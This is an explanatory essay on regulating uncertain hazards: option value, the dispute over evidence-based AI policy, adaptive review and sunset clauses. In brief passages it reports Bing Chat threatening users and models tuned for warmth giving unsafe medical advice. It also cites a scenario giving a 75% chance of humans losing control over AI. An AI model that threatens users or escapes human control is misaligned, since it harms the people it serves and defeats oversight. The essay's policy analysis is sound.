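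Suppose a new pesticide would earn farmers 10 a year for two years but has a 10% chance of permanently poisoning the groundwater, a loss of 150. Allowing it now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5. By the expected-loss test, allowing it is also better than banning it, since a two-year ban costs 20 and prevents an average loss of 15.

Now suppose a laboratory study will show by the end of the first year whether the pesticide is harmful. If the regulator waits, the farmers earn nothing in the first year. In the second year, there is a 90% chance that she can safely allow the pesticide, which earns 10, and a 10% chance that she bans it. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she should wait, although under the simple test she would allow the pesticide.

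Without the study, waiting would be worth nothing, because she would refuse at the start of the second year, when the gain would be 10 and the average loss 15. The quasi-option value is therefore 9. Another common measure, the Dixit–Pindyck option value from the theory of investment, is 4, which is the value of waiting (9) minus the value of allowing now (5). Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from waiting, given that one will learn.

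With these payoffs, the pesticide passes the simple test whenever the chance of harm is below about 13%. If the regulator takes the study into account, though, she should wait whenever the chance is above about 7%. Below that, the pesticide is so likely to be safe that losing a year would outweigh the study's expected benefit.

The quality of the study matters just as much. Suppose it never flags a safe pesticide but misses half of the harmful ones. Waiting is then worth only 2, less than allowing the pesticide immediately. The study has to catch at least 71% of harmful pesticides for waiting to make sense.

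### Evidence that only use can produce

In *passive learning*, evidence arrives whether or not the activity goes ahead, as it does from the laboratory study. In *active learning*, somebody has to carry out the activity to find out what it does, as with mergers. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* models a regulator who gets better information about an activity's side effects only after a firm has begun it, when undoing it is costly.

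If spraying the pesticide is the only way to find out whether it is harmful, the regulator learns nothing from a ban. She can instead allow it on a tenth of the land for a year. This trial earns 1 and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 15, a tenth of the full loss. If no harm appears, the farmers use the pesticide everywhere in the second year and earn 10. The expected value over both years is 1 − (0.1 × 15) + (0.9 × 10) = 8.5.

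| First-year decision | Value if a study reveals the hazard | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everywhere | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 |
| Allow on a tenth of the land | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Arrow and Fisher considered only full development or none, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when partial development is possible. The trial, for example, is nearly as good as waiting in the first column and much better in the second, so a regulator who doesn't know how the evidence will arrive has a strong reason to choose it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) addresses a similar uncertainty. According to the summary by Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an adaptive speed limit on a technology gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about its dangers.

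The trial is worthwhile, however, only because spraying a smaller area does less damage. An engineered virus that escapes from one laboratory could cause the same pandemic as one that escapes from ten. If the trial could cause the full loss of 150, it would be worth 1 + 10 − 15 = −4, which is worse than either a ban or full use. A trial also has to be large enough and long enough to reveal the harm.

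Developers can test for some dangerous abilities before release, but other failures depend on how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. The change made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so waiting for another round of the same tests would not have exposed the problem.

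### When better science justifies more caution now

In the pesticide example, expecting the laboratory study soon was a reason to be more careful until it came. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that when people choose how much of a product to use, and the damage depends on how much has built up, as with carbon dioxide, the prospect of better science justifies more care only under restrictive conditions.

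In a model by Gollier and his co-authors, people consume a product in two periods. Part of what they consume in the first period remains in the environment, and the accumulated stock does an unknown amount of damage in the second. Between the periods, scientists report on how harmful each unit is. The question is whether people should consume less in the first period if they expect a more informative report.

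A better report has two opposing effects on how much people sacrifice today. It lets them match their later consumption to the real danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to sacrifice now. But it also makes their later consumption vary more with the news, so their future looks more uncertain from today. People who save more when their future income looks risky will respond by consuming less now.

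The second effect outweighs the first only if *prudence*, which measures how strongly people save against future risk, is more than twice *absolute risk aversion*, which measures how much they dislike risk. If *v* is the utility of consumption in the second period, absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, and the condition is *P* > 2*A*. For the utility functions that economists use most, in which a constant γ measures relative risk aversion, *A* is γ and *P* is γ + 1, each divided by consumption. The condition is then γ < 1, which means that doubling someone's consumption reduces the value of an extra unit by less than half. If it reduces the value by exactly half, better science doesn't change how much people should consume now, and if it reduces the value by more, they should consume more now.

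Gollier and colleagues illustrate this with a product that is equally likely to be slightly beneficial or slightly harmful on balance. They compare a useless report with one that shifts the odds from 50–50 to 70–30 either way. With γ = 0.5, the prospect of the informative report cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if society also cannot remove the accumulated stock. With γ = 2 and a stock that can be removed, the same prospect raises first-period consumption. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and the high returns on shares would imply a value of about 30, so nobody can take the condition for granted. For most other utility functions, whether the prospect of information lowers consumption depends on the type of hazard.

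This result concerns only how the prospect of better science changes the right amount of caution. A strict rule can still pass the expected-loss test in a society with γ = 2. But the claim that scientists will know more in five years is not enough on its own to justify either strict rules or no rules until then.

### What a strict rule can make permanent

In the pesticide example, the only permanent loss was the groundwater, but strict rules can cause permanent losses too. Factories that buy pollution equipment with no other use can't get their money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Gollier and his co-authors cite a model of climate policy by the economist Charles Kolstad in which a society that has cut its emissions cannot quickly reverse the cuts. This kind of irreversibility favours less precaution while the science is unsettled, the opposite of Arrow and Fisher's result.

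Lost benefits can also be permanent. A farmer can spray next year, but a patient who dies this year gains nothing from a drug approved next year. If the first year's benefit in the pesticide example were 15 instead of 10, allowing the product now would be worth 10 and waiting would still be worth 9.

A rule may also stay in force after the reason for it is gone. Waiting was worth 9 only because the regulator was certain to lift the ban if the study found the pesticide safe. If there is more than a 44% chance that she would keep the ban anyway, because a competitor lobbied for it or nobody got round to reviewing it, she should allow the pesticide now, despite the risk. Regulators kept a rule too long when they went on requiring extra metal in cast parts. The danger is greatest when learning is active, since a ban then prevents people from collecting the evidence that could end it. NIH avoided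 this in the 1970s by allowing the polyoma experiment under strict containment.

A loose rule can also become entrenched, as Collingridge warned, so a regulator can't judge which option is easier to reverse by strictness alone. She has to ask who would oppose each reversal and how much power they would have by then. She can also make waiting more attractive by establishing a credible way to lift the strict rule before she adopts it.

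### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Bengio and colleagues say that regulators of AI face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The most capable models improve from month to month, while major laws take years to draft and implement. Developers also know things about their models that outsiders don't, including what went wrong in training and how the models did in internal tests. Their report makes no policy recommendation, and researchers who accept its description of the problem still disagree about what to do first.

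In September 2024, California was debating SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from advanced AI models. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month, also citing the need for evidence.

Critics sometimes underrate the case for a high standard of evidence. A law based on a poor understanding of the danger may prevent little of it, which lowers the *L* in the expected-loss test, and the law may stay in force long after its flaws are widely known. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that American and European policies already used training-compute thresholds that no solid evidence supported. They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that an AI model adds to what people can already do with tools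 such as search engines. The test should use marginal risk because restricting a model doesn't prevent harm that a search engine would have made just as easy.

They also called for gathering evidence actively, through more research on risks, reports of harm after release, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with real-world monitoring. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-enabled cyberattack is could still agree in advance on what the government should do if models acquired the necessary skills.

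Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, so they know more about openly offensive statements than about subtle bias. A run of successes can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Nine successes rule out only a failure rate above roughly 30% per flight, by the rule of thumb for harmless trials.

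Casper and his co-authors also point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent years calling for more research because delay suited them. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". They also note that five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen signatories had company ties that it did not list. Those ties are a reason to check the proposal's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

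Economic theory supports part of this worry. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models a decision-maker who relies on someone else to gather and disclose evidence. That person may want her to act later or sooner than she should, and chooses what to find out and reveal accordingly. Tobacco companies wanted regulators to act later. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges that the motives of AI companies are less clear, because some of their leaders publicise AI's dangers. A cynical explanation is that they hope regulators will then turn to them for guidance. Either way, a government that waits for evidence from the companies it may regulate is relying on sources with a stake in its decision.

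Casper and his co-authors therefore separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, while *process* regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Limited knowledge may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but Casper and his co-authors think it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list fifteen, including protection for whistleblowers and assessments by independent outsiders.

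The pesticide example shows how much such a rule might be worth. When the study missed half of all harmful products, the regulator's best choice was to allow the pesticide at once, for a value of 5. If a disclosure rule gave the scientists better data, so that they caught 90% of harmful products, waiting would be worth 7.6. The rule would then be worth adopting if it cost less than 2.6, the difference between the two values, even though it would not itself protect the groundwater.

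Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and his co-authors respond to the complaint that their rules would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. This reply is weaker when the complaint is about small developers, who have made no such promise. Casper and his co-authors also accept that reporting rules can lead to heavier regulation, as some critics worry, but point out that lawmakers would first have to find the reported information persuasive.

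The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also thought transparency requirements would help people analyse risks, and suggested a registry of capable models. They wanted more study of who should disclose what, whereas Casper's group would impose disclosure duties first and learn from the results. Casper's group seems right about disclosure, because the duties are relatively cheap and lawmakers can withdraw them. The evidence needed to design better ones will also be hard to get while companies decide what outsiders see.

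The harder question is how long to postpone substantive rules. Bommasani's group asked for a high evidentiary standard but did not specify one, and Casper's group objects that existing reports could arguably count as already meeting some of the first group's milestones. Without a specified level, anyone who dislikes the result can keep asking for more evidence, just as they can keep asking to extend a precaution that has no end date. Process rules produce evidence but may not stop a disaster that happens before anyone has acted on that evidence. If a danger is both severe and permanent, a temporary substantive rule can be justified on incomplete evidence, provided that the delay will help people learn something or build better protection.

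The main unknown in recent proposals to slow frontier AI is how much a delay would achieve. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next frontier model until January 2027. It also reports that the company asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. Gan assumes that a delay helps only if safety research uses the time to reduce risk, and nobody has measured how quickly it does so. In his scenario, based on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, humans have a 75% probability of losing control over AI if development continues at full speed. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, the danger from a given model would halve every 2.9 months. A 90-day wait would then halve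 the danger about once, but the last model in the scenario needs almost six halvings to bring its monthly risk down to the proposed limit.

A pause doesn't remove all the danger, because models already in use can still cause harm. Gan also finds that the best time for a pause is uncertain. Later research may be more productive because the models are better, but waiting for it leaves earlier models running with less protection. In one version of his scenario, safety research is just productive enough for a long initial research period to work. This reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the research is less productive, the same plan can't keep the danger under the limit within the permitted delay. Congress would have to choose the length of a pause before knowing how productive the research would be.

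## Regulation that plans its own revision

A legislature in that position can set a waiting period now, pay for research that will show whether it chose well, and commit to deciding again once the results are in. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call this *planned adaptation*. It requires a commitment in advance to re-evaluate the policy from scratch, and a systematic effort to have new facts ready when that happens. NIH's 1976 promise to review its Guidelines every year met the first requirement on paper but not in practice, and did not meet the second.

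### Thirty-two candidates and five programmes

American presidents have been telling agencies to re-examine old rules since the 1970s. Jimmy Carter ordered periodic reviews in 1978, and Ronald Reagan issued his own order in 1981. In 1992 George H. W. Bush gave every agency 90 days to weed out unnecessary rules, and Bill Clinton later set up another programme. Only Bush's initiative left a public record of what the agencies did. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who advised on it, still found it "difficult to pinpoint specific changes that resulted".

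McCray and his co-authors started from a summary of the Bush reviews by two government lawyers. The summary covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only eleven cases worth examining. Officials, lawyers and others suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32.

The researchers excluded more than half of these initiatives, either because they couldn't confirm that an initiative had happened or because it had changed nothing of substance. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any had been kept. A few of the remaining agencies had changed rules without collecting new facts about their effects. The highway safety agency had produced a series of studies of how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

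Five programmes met both conditions.

| Programme | Where the new evidence comes from | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | Health research, with a review due every five years | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Aircraft safety | Investigations of accidents and near misses | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Drug safety | Reports of side effects after approval | Food and Drug Administration |
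| Human nutrient allowances | Expert panels at the National Academies | Agencies that set food labels and dietary advice |
| Animal nutrient requirements | Expert panels, species by species | State governments that regulate feed |

The figure of five in 32 overstates how common planned adaptation is, because every candidate was already considered an attempt at revision, but the search was also informal and may have missed good examples. Because the survey chose programmes for their design, it shows that governments can run planned adaptation, but not that the resulting rules are better.

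Agencies avoid planned revision partly because, as Oye described, they fear looking arbitrary. McCray and his co-authors add that it seems unfair to force a firm to obey a rule that the agency may soon soften, and some officials said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. Outsiders' failure to demand reviews is more puzzling, since somebody loses every fight over a new rule. Firms' dislike of changing rules explains part of this, and McCray and his co-authors guess that public-interest groups expect to be at a disadvantage in every review. In the best-known programmes, the push for reviews came from outside the agency, usually from Congress.

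A rule that everyone regards as permanent also weakens demand for research that might correct it. A scheduled review gives scientists and their funders a date by which a finding could affect the rule, but the work still needs funding. The National Academies used to update the human nutrient allowances about every five years with core funding from NIH. That funding ended in 1995, and each review since then has had to wait for a group of sponsors. At the IRGC conference in 2016, Granger Morgan said research is often the weaker part of adaptive systems, even for air quality.

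### One cycle of the air quality standards

In 1977 Congress required EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The requirement was a last-minute addition to a much larger law. In each review, EPA's research staff summarise what scientists know about a pollutant's health effects, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials then recommend keeping or changing the limit, and the head of EPA decides.

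The most important of these limits apply to *particulate matter*, meaning soot, dust and other fine particles in the air. According to figures that McCray and colleagues cite, clean air rules produce about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all US federal regulation. Particle controls account for some 90% of that, so about two-thirds of the total depends on setting the particle limits roughly correctly.

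EPA first measured all airborne particles together. In 1987 it narrowed the standard to particles less than 10 micrometres across. In 1997, after studies had linked deaths to even smaller particles, it added limits for those below 2.5 micrometres. Congress then gave EPA more money for particle research than the agency had requested. A National Academies committee helped direct a ten-year research programme towards the knowledge gaps that would matter most for later reviews.

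The next review should have ended in 2002. EPA finished it in September 2006, after campaigners sued and obtained a deadline. The review both tightened and loosened the rules. EPA cut the daily limit for the smallest particles from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre, and it abolished the annual limit for coarser ones because the evidence did not tie long-term exposure to illness. It left the annual limit for the smallest particles at 15, although its scientific advisers had recommended 13 to 14. In 2009 a court told EPA to justify that decision properly, and in 2012 the agency lowered the limit to 12.

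Lowering the limit from 15 to 12 therefore took fifteen years instead of five. The old limit stays in force while a review is late, so delay helps anyone who prefers that limit. McCray and his co-authors are not very worried about this and suggest that a longer interval between reviews might suit the pace of the science. Keeping the advisers separate from the decision-makers seems to have mattered more than the timetable. Because the scientists had put their recommended range on record, everyone could see that the head of EPA had chosen a limit outside it, and a court could ask why.

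Politics still affects the decision despite this separation. EPA lowered the annual limit again in 2024, to 9, and in November 2025, under a new president, asked a court to strike down that limit.

### Aviation safety and the cargo door

Aviation safety has no comparable timetable. Planning for revision means keeping investigators ready to gather evidence from every civil air accident. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew out over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended changes to the door, but the FAA, which certifies aircraft, let the manufacturer make changes voluntarily. The FAA made the changes compulsory only after the same type of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris in March 1974, killing all 346 people on board.

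The evidence had been available for almost two years, but the link between the people who had it and the people who could change the rule failed. At the time, the Board belonged to the same department as the FAA, and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting its advice. Congress made the Board independent in 1975. FAA staff may still help with an investigation, but they may not take part in deciding the probable cause.

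The Board cannot change a rule itself, so it relies on publicity, including a list of its "Most Wanted" improvements. By the time of the 2010 survey, it had issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80% of them. The 80% figure doesn't show how quickly they acted or whether they rejected the most expensive advice. The design also favours tightening, because investigators look for precautions that were missing before an accident and don't study safe flights to find unnecessary ones. The periodic reviews of air pollutants, by contrast, start from all the evidence about a limit and have sometimes led to a looser one.

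### Signposts and adaptation pathways

A review clause specifies when to reconsider a rule but not how to change it. The policy analyst Warren Walker and his colleagues proposed a method in which planners also prepare the responses. Planners adopt a basic policy and list the ways it could fail. For each one, they choose a *signpost*, which is information to track, and a threshold that triggers a prepared response. The response may defend the policy, correct it or take advantage of an unexpected opportunity. If the original assumptions no longer hold, the planners start again. IRGC's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) quotes their argument that the changes then belong to "a larger, recognized process" and no longer have to be improvised each time.

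In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, Walker and two colleagues combined this idea with *adaptation pathways*, maps of the order in which a planner could take different actions. Each action has a *tipping point*, the condition under which it stops meeting the target and the planner has to switch to another. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) distinguishes adaptive regulation, which changes a rule in response to monitoring, from pathways, which arrange a sequence of actions to keep later options open.

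The best-known application is the Dutch Delta Programme, which protects a country with almost a third of its land below sea level. In 1953 a North Sea storm breached the dykes in more than 65 places and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Judge and Petersen point out in *Planned Adaptive Regulation* that people had foreseen many of the risks, but the money and political agreement to deal with them came only after the disaster. A second commission in 2007 tried to prepare the country before another flood. The Delta Act of 2012 then created a long-term fund, an annual report to parliament and an independent Delta Commissioner. The commissioner can convene people and draft the investment programme but has no formal power to make decisions.

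Judge and Petersen illustrate pathways with a generic map in which the existing defences will start to miss their targets in four years and planners can choose among four actions. Actions A and D meet the targets for a century in every scenario. Action B reaches its tipping point after about nine years. Action C lasts the century in most scenarios but fails after about 82 years in one. If A and D are expensive, a planner might sensibly start with B, provided that nine years is long enough to learn more and B doesn't rule out a later switch.

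Thresholds on such a map have to allow for the time the next action takes. Suppose a storm barrier stops being adequate once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, the government must decide to replace the barrier when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If the rise speeds up to 2 centimetres a year, the government must decide at 10 centimetres. The threshold for acting therefore depends on how fast the hazard is changing, and a regulator who watches only its level will act too late when change accelerates.

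The Dutch programme assigns this monitoring to a Signal Group of research institutes for water, climate and land use. The group advises the government on when to trigger the decisions in the programme's pathways, and its findings inform a review of the whole strategy every six years. The programme has fourteen pathways that run to 2100 and an average budget of €1.25 billion a year until 2032.

Evidence has also changed what the Dutch measure. Their older standards set the acceptable probability that water would rise above a dyke. After more than a decade of research, the government replaced them in 2017 with standards based on the probability that a person would die in a flood, which may not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. The new standards also cover dykes that collapse from poor maintenance without overflowing, and an area can meet them by having a good evacuation plan or building on higher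 ground.

Dutch planners found tipping points hard to determine, and the value of flexibility was often too complex to calculate. The latest six-year review left the programme's direction unchanged, but severe droughts had raised concern that a 30-year construction timetable might be too slow. It is also hard to tell whether the country is adapting fast enough. New dykes are easy to count, but the floods that would test them are very rare, so a decade without one is little evidence that the strategy works.

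The Netherlands also had agreement on the goal and a tradition of shared water management dating from the 13th century. By contrast, opponents of shale gas in Europe resisted even pilot projects and exploratory wells because they feared that the first would lead to more, David Reiner of Cambridge told the IRGC conference. Regulators can't learn from a trial in stages if the public doesn't trust them to stop after the first stage.

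### How often to review, and at what cost

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) reports that at least 20 US statutes require reviews at fixed intervals, and at least 20 others say only "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies do these reviews inconsistently because they lack staff, dislike criticising their own work, or worry about unsettling the people who have to comply. Interviews with officials suggested that reviews are more likely to happen when a statute specifically requires them, when it gives a number of years, and when the agency treats evaluation as continuous work rather than a rush to meet a deadline.

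Agencies may also disagree with the president or Congress about what a review is for. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, separate three goals: checking that a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning how to regulate better. They blame part of the slow progress on giving these tasks to institutions poorly suited to them. For example, an agency may be the right body to improve its own rule, but it has little reason to publicise how badly it forecast the costs.

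The statutes that set a review interval usually include no reason for choosing it. Bennear and Wiener would make reviews more frequent where knowledge changes quickly and less frequent where they cost a lot. Suppose a review costs 4 million, and the yearly loss from an outdated rule starts at zero after each review and grows steadily by 0.5 million a year. Reviews and losses together then cost an average of 2 million a year if the rule is reviewed every four years, and 2.5 million if it is reviewed every two years or every eight. In general, if a review costs *K* and the yearly loss grows by *r* each year, the best interval is √(2*K*/*r*) years. If knowledge changes four times as fast, *r* quadruples and the best interval halves, to two years in this example. The calculation assumes that each review corrects the rule, which the American record gives little reason to expect.

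It also leaves out how uncertainty burdens people who have to plan. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* notes that the rule of law depends partly on stability, and that law professor Aaron Nielson has defended some regulatory "ossification" because it protects settled expectations.

IRGC usually replies that conditions change anyway, and that a supposedly final rule goes out of date until a crisis forces an abrupt overhaul. With a planned review, a firm at least knows when the rule may change and what evidence will count. This is a good reply to someone who expects unrevised rules to be stable, but it is less convincing when the result of the review depends on who holds office.

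In 2012 the American government set fuel-economy targets for cars built up to 2025 and scheduled a review halfway through. John Graham of Indiana University warned at the IRGC conference that falling oil prices had put the original cost–benefit case at risk, which is the kind of change a review is meant to address. In January 2017, a week before a change of president, EPA decided to keep the targets for 2022 to 2025. In April 2018 the new administration decided that they were too strict, although engines and oil prices had changed much less than the government had since the earlier decision. It relaxed the targets in 2020.

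*Technology Speed Limits*, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, presents a theoretical model of an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a technology may grow in each period. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, it is the only one that is *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator will still want to follow it later and doesn't need to bind herself in advance. A firm could therefore rely on the cap without a promise from her. But the result applies to a regulator whose aims stay the same, and an election can replace her with someone with different aims.

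### Extreme risks and people who react

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (September 2026), Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener recommend adaptive rules as the default. But they recognise that ongoing review is not enough to handle extreme outcomes or people's responses to the rule itself.

Rowell and Wiener want regulators to specify extreme outcomes, whether disasters or enormous benefits, and then work through scenarios before there is any sign of them. Ordinary monitoring may show nothing until a disaster happens. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* goes further, calling adaptive management in natural resources inappropriate where an outcome is irreversible or nobody can change the decision later.

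That seems too sweeping a reason to reject adaptive rules for dangerous technologies, since a strict rule that regulators can relax is also adaptive. The objection does rule out starting with a loose rule and using the first catastrophe as the signal to tighten it. Regulators would need to track earlier, less damaging events, as aviation investigators do with near misses.

Rowell and Wiener call a risk "reactive" when a technology or the people operating it respond to a rule, for instance by evading it or provoking a backlash. They recommend trying to prevent harm and also preparing to cope with the harm that remains, much as the Dutch standards take account of evacuation as well as dykes.

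*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn where the legal boundary lies once regulators write rules that computers can read. Ordinary adaptive updating reduced consumer harm only from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale and had almost no reliable effect on how many firms crowded the boundary. A version designed to counter gaming reduced harm by 0.025 and also reduced the crowding. These results depend on the modellers' assumptions about behaviour, but they illustrate why a regulator who keeps updating a rule may only be giving firms a new boundary to approach. As an inexpensive precaution, Morgan suggested having a "red team" look for ways to game a rule before it takes effect, while it is still easy to fix.

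Some critics would prefer to have no special rules for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a pattern of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press to ChatGPT. It argues that the resulting laws entrench established firms, suppress experiments and replace long-standing legal principles with brittle new rules. Planned revision addresses the brittleness but does little about entrenchment, because established firms can afford to attend every review. General principles such as negligence adapt without a review clause, as courts apply them to new facts. But courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, so this route is least attractive for the extreme risks that worry Rowell and Wiener.

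### The review clauses in EU digital law

European Union laws on digital technology contain more clauses that require a review than clauses that define when to act on one. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, scored eight EU laws from 2022 to 2024 against fourteen features of an adaptive law, including duties to collect data and a timetable for review. The laws cover data, online platforms, computer chips, cybersecurity and AI.

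About three-quarters of the laws require someone to collect data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act requires monitoring in real time, and only for very large platforms. Six use phrases such as "where appropriate", which Schrepel reads as making a required review optional. In all eight, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can start a revision. Schrepel concludes that the EU has built ways to monitor its laws' effects but not to respond automatically to the findings.

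The AI Act plans for its own revision better than most regulation does. The Commission must review the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and its provisions on governance every four years. An AI Board of national representatives can propose changes. The Act also names developments that could justify revising it, such as technological breakthroughs and new risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission may propose a revision on those grounds, but it does not have to. The Act does not say how large a breakthrough must be to justify a revision, so nobody can show that the Commission has missed one.

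The Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had no single purpose, so lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, including a threshold for training compute that the Commission can later change. They could do this fairly easily because the Act was still a draft. If it had already been law, they would have needed new legislation to change its basic categories, because updating the lists would not have been enough.

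Schrepel thinks even annual reviews are too slow for AI, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, will not have its first review until 2030. He wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups to be able to force a review when an indicator reaches a set level, and companies to send regulators data that computers can process continuously. This would prevent a single institution from ignoring the evidence. But it would also add to the reviews that agencies already struggle to complete, and give well-organised lobbies more opportunities to apply pressure. Since the EU treaties reserve most legislative proposals for the Commission, outsiders could usually compel it to consider a change but not to propose one.

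Schrepel's scores measure what the laws provide for, not what officials do with them. The two can differ, and many of the candidates in the American survey were published promises that nobody could confirm. *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), by Steven Wegener, proposes a milder approach than Schrepel's. Agencies would write a learning plan for each rule and compare their original assumptions with the results at scheduled but nonbinding review points. This avoids forcing agencies into pointless reviews, but the lack of a binding requirement is also what most often let American agencies skip useful ones. Bennear and Wiener's evidence suggests that a legislature should at least fix the review interval in the statute, even if it leaves the outcome of each review open.

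## Rules that expire or start on a date or condition

A review clause, even one with a fixed interval, leaves a rule in force if officials finish the review late or ignore its findings. Under a sunset clause, the rule ends unless lawmakers vote to renew it. Lawmakers can order the same study under either clause, but a sunset clause means that the rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, need to win a vote afterwards.

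### What happens if nobody votes

Suppose a law needs the agreement of two chambers and a president, and each has an 80% chance of favouring a particular rule when it is due to expire. If they decide independently, all three favour renewal only 51% of the time, so a sunset clause ends the rule in almost half of cases. To repeal a permanent rule, all three would have to oppose it, which happens less than 1% of the time. In practice, party ties mean they don't decide independently, but the default still determines the outcome whenever they disagree.

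The default also affects what each side can demand. Under a sunset clause, any of the three can let the rule lapse, so each can ask for something in return for renewing it, such as a narrower power or a new duty to report. Under a review clause, the rule's defenders need only one of the three to block a change. The side that needs the vote usually has to produce the evidence, so a critic of a permanent rule has to show that it is failing, while an agency that wants to keep an expiring power has to show that the power is useful. Putting this burden on the agency helps when it holds most of the information, although the agency then chooses what to reveal.

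Some expiry dates work more like review clauses. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend certain parts of the Act for five years from August 2024, and the Commission must report on this power before the period ends. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the end of the period.

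Lawmakers choosing between these defaults have to decide which mistake would be worse. As in the pesticide example, an expiry date reduces the risk that a temporary ban outlasts the reason for it. But if a rule guards against a rare catastrophe, losing it through deadlock may be worse than keeping an outdated version. Lawmakers can also put the expiry date on an exemption from a strict rule, so that the rule applies again if nobody acts.

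### Whether expiry dates produce learning

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the main theoretical case for sunset clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Lawmakers who respond to a newly recognised danger know least about it when they first vote. An expiry date gives them a second vote, when they can see how the rule has worked. A law passed in a panic also does less damage if it expires automatically. Gersen does not establish that lawmakers use this chance to learn.

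Rules that are set to expire often don't. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it about sixteen times before making it permanent in 2015. A temporary tax cut looks cheaper in budget forecasts, so Congress had a reason to keep setting expiry dates that was unrelated to evaluating the credit.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the law professor Sofia Ranchordás examines a more deliberate method, the experimental law. Such a law departs from the usual rules for a limited time, often for a limited group or area, so that officials can compare the results before lawmakers extend it to everyone or drop it. Critics object that it treats similar people differently. Ranchordás thinks the difference can be justified if it is temporary and serves a real test, and she recommends experimental laws for new technologies.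 She also finds that lawmakers often fail to define success in advance or to evaluate the experiment properly.

Even a proper evaluation may not decide whether an expiring rule is renewed. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years and ordered a study of the ban's effects. In 2004 the criminologist Christopher Koper reported that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably. The ban lapsed that September, which fits the evidence, but many of the lawmakers who let it lapse had opposed it from the start.

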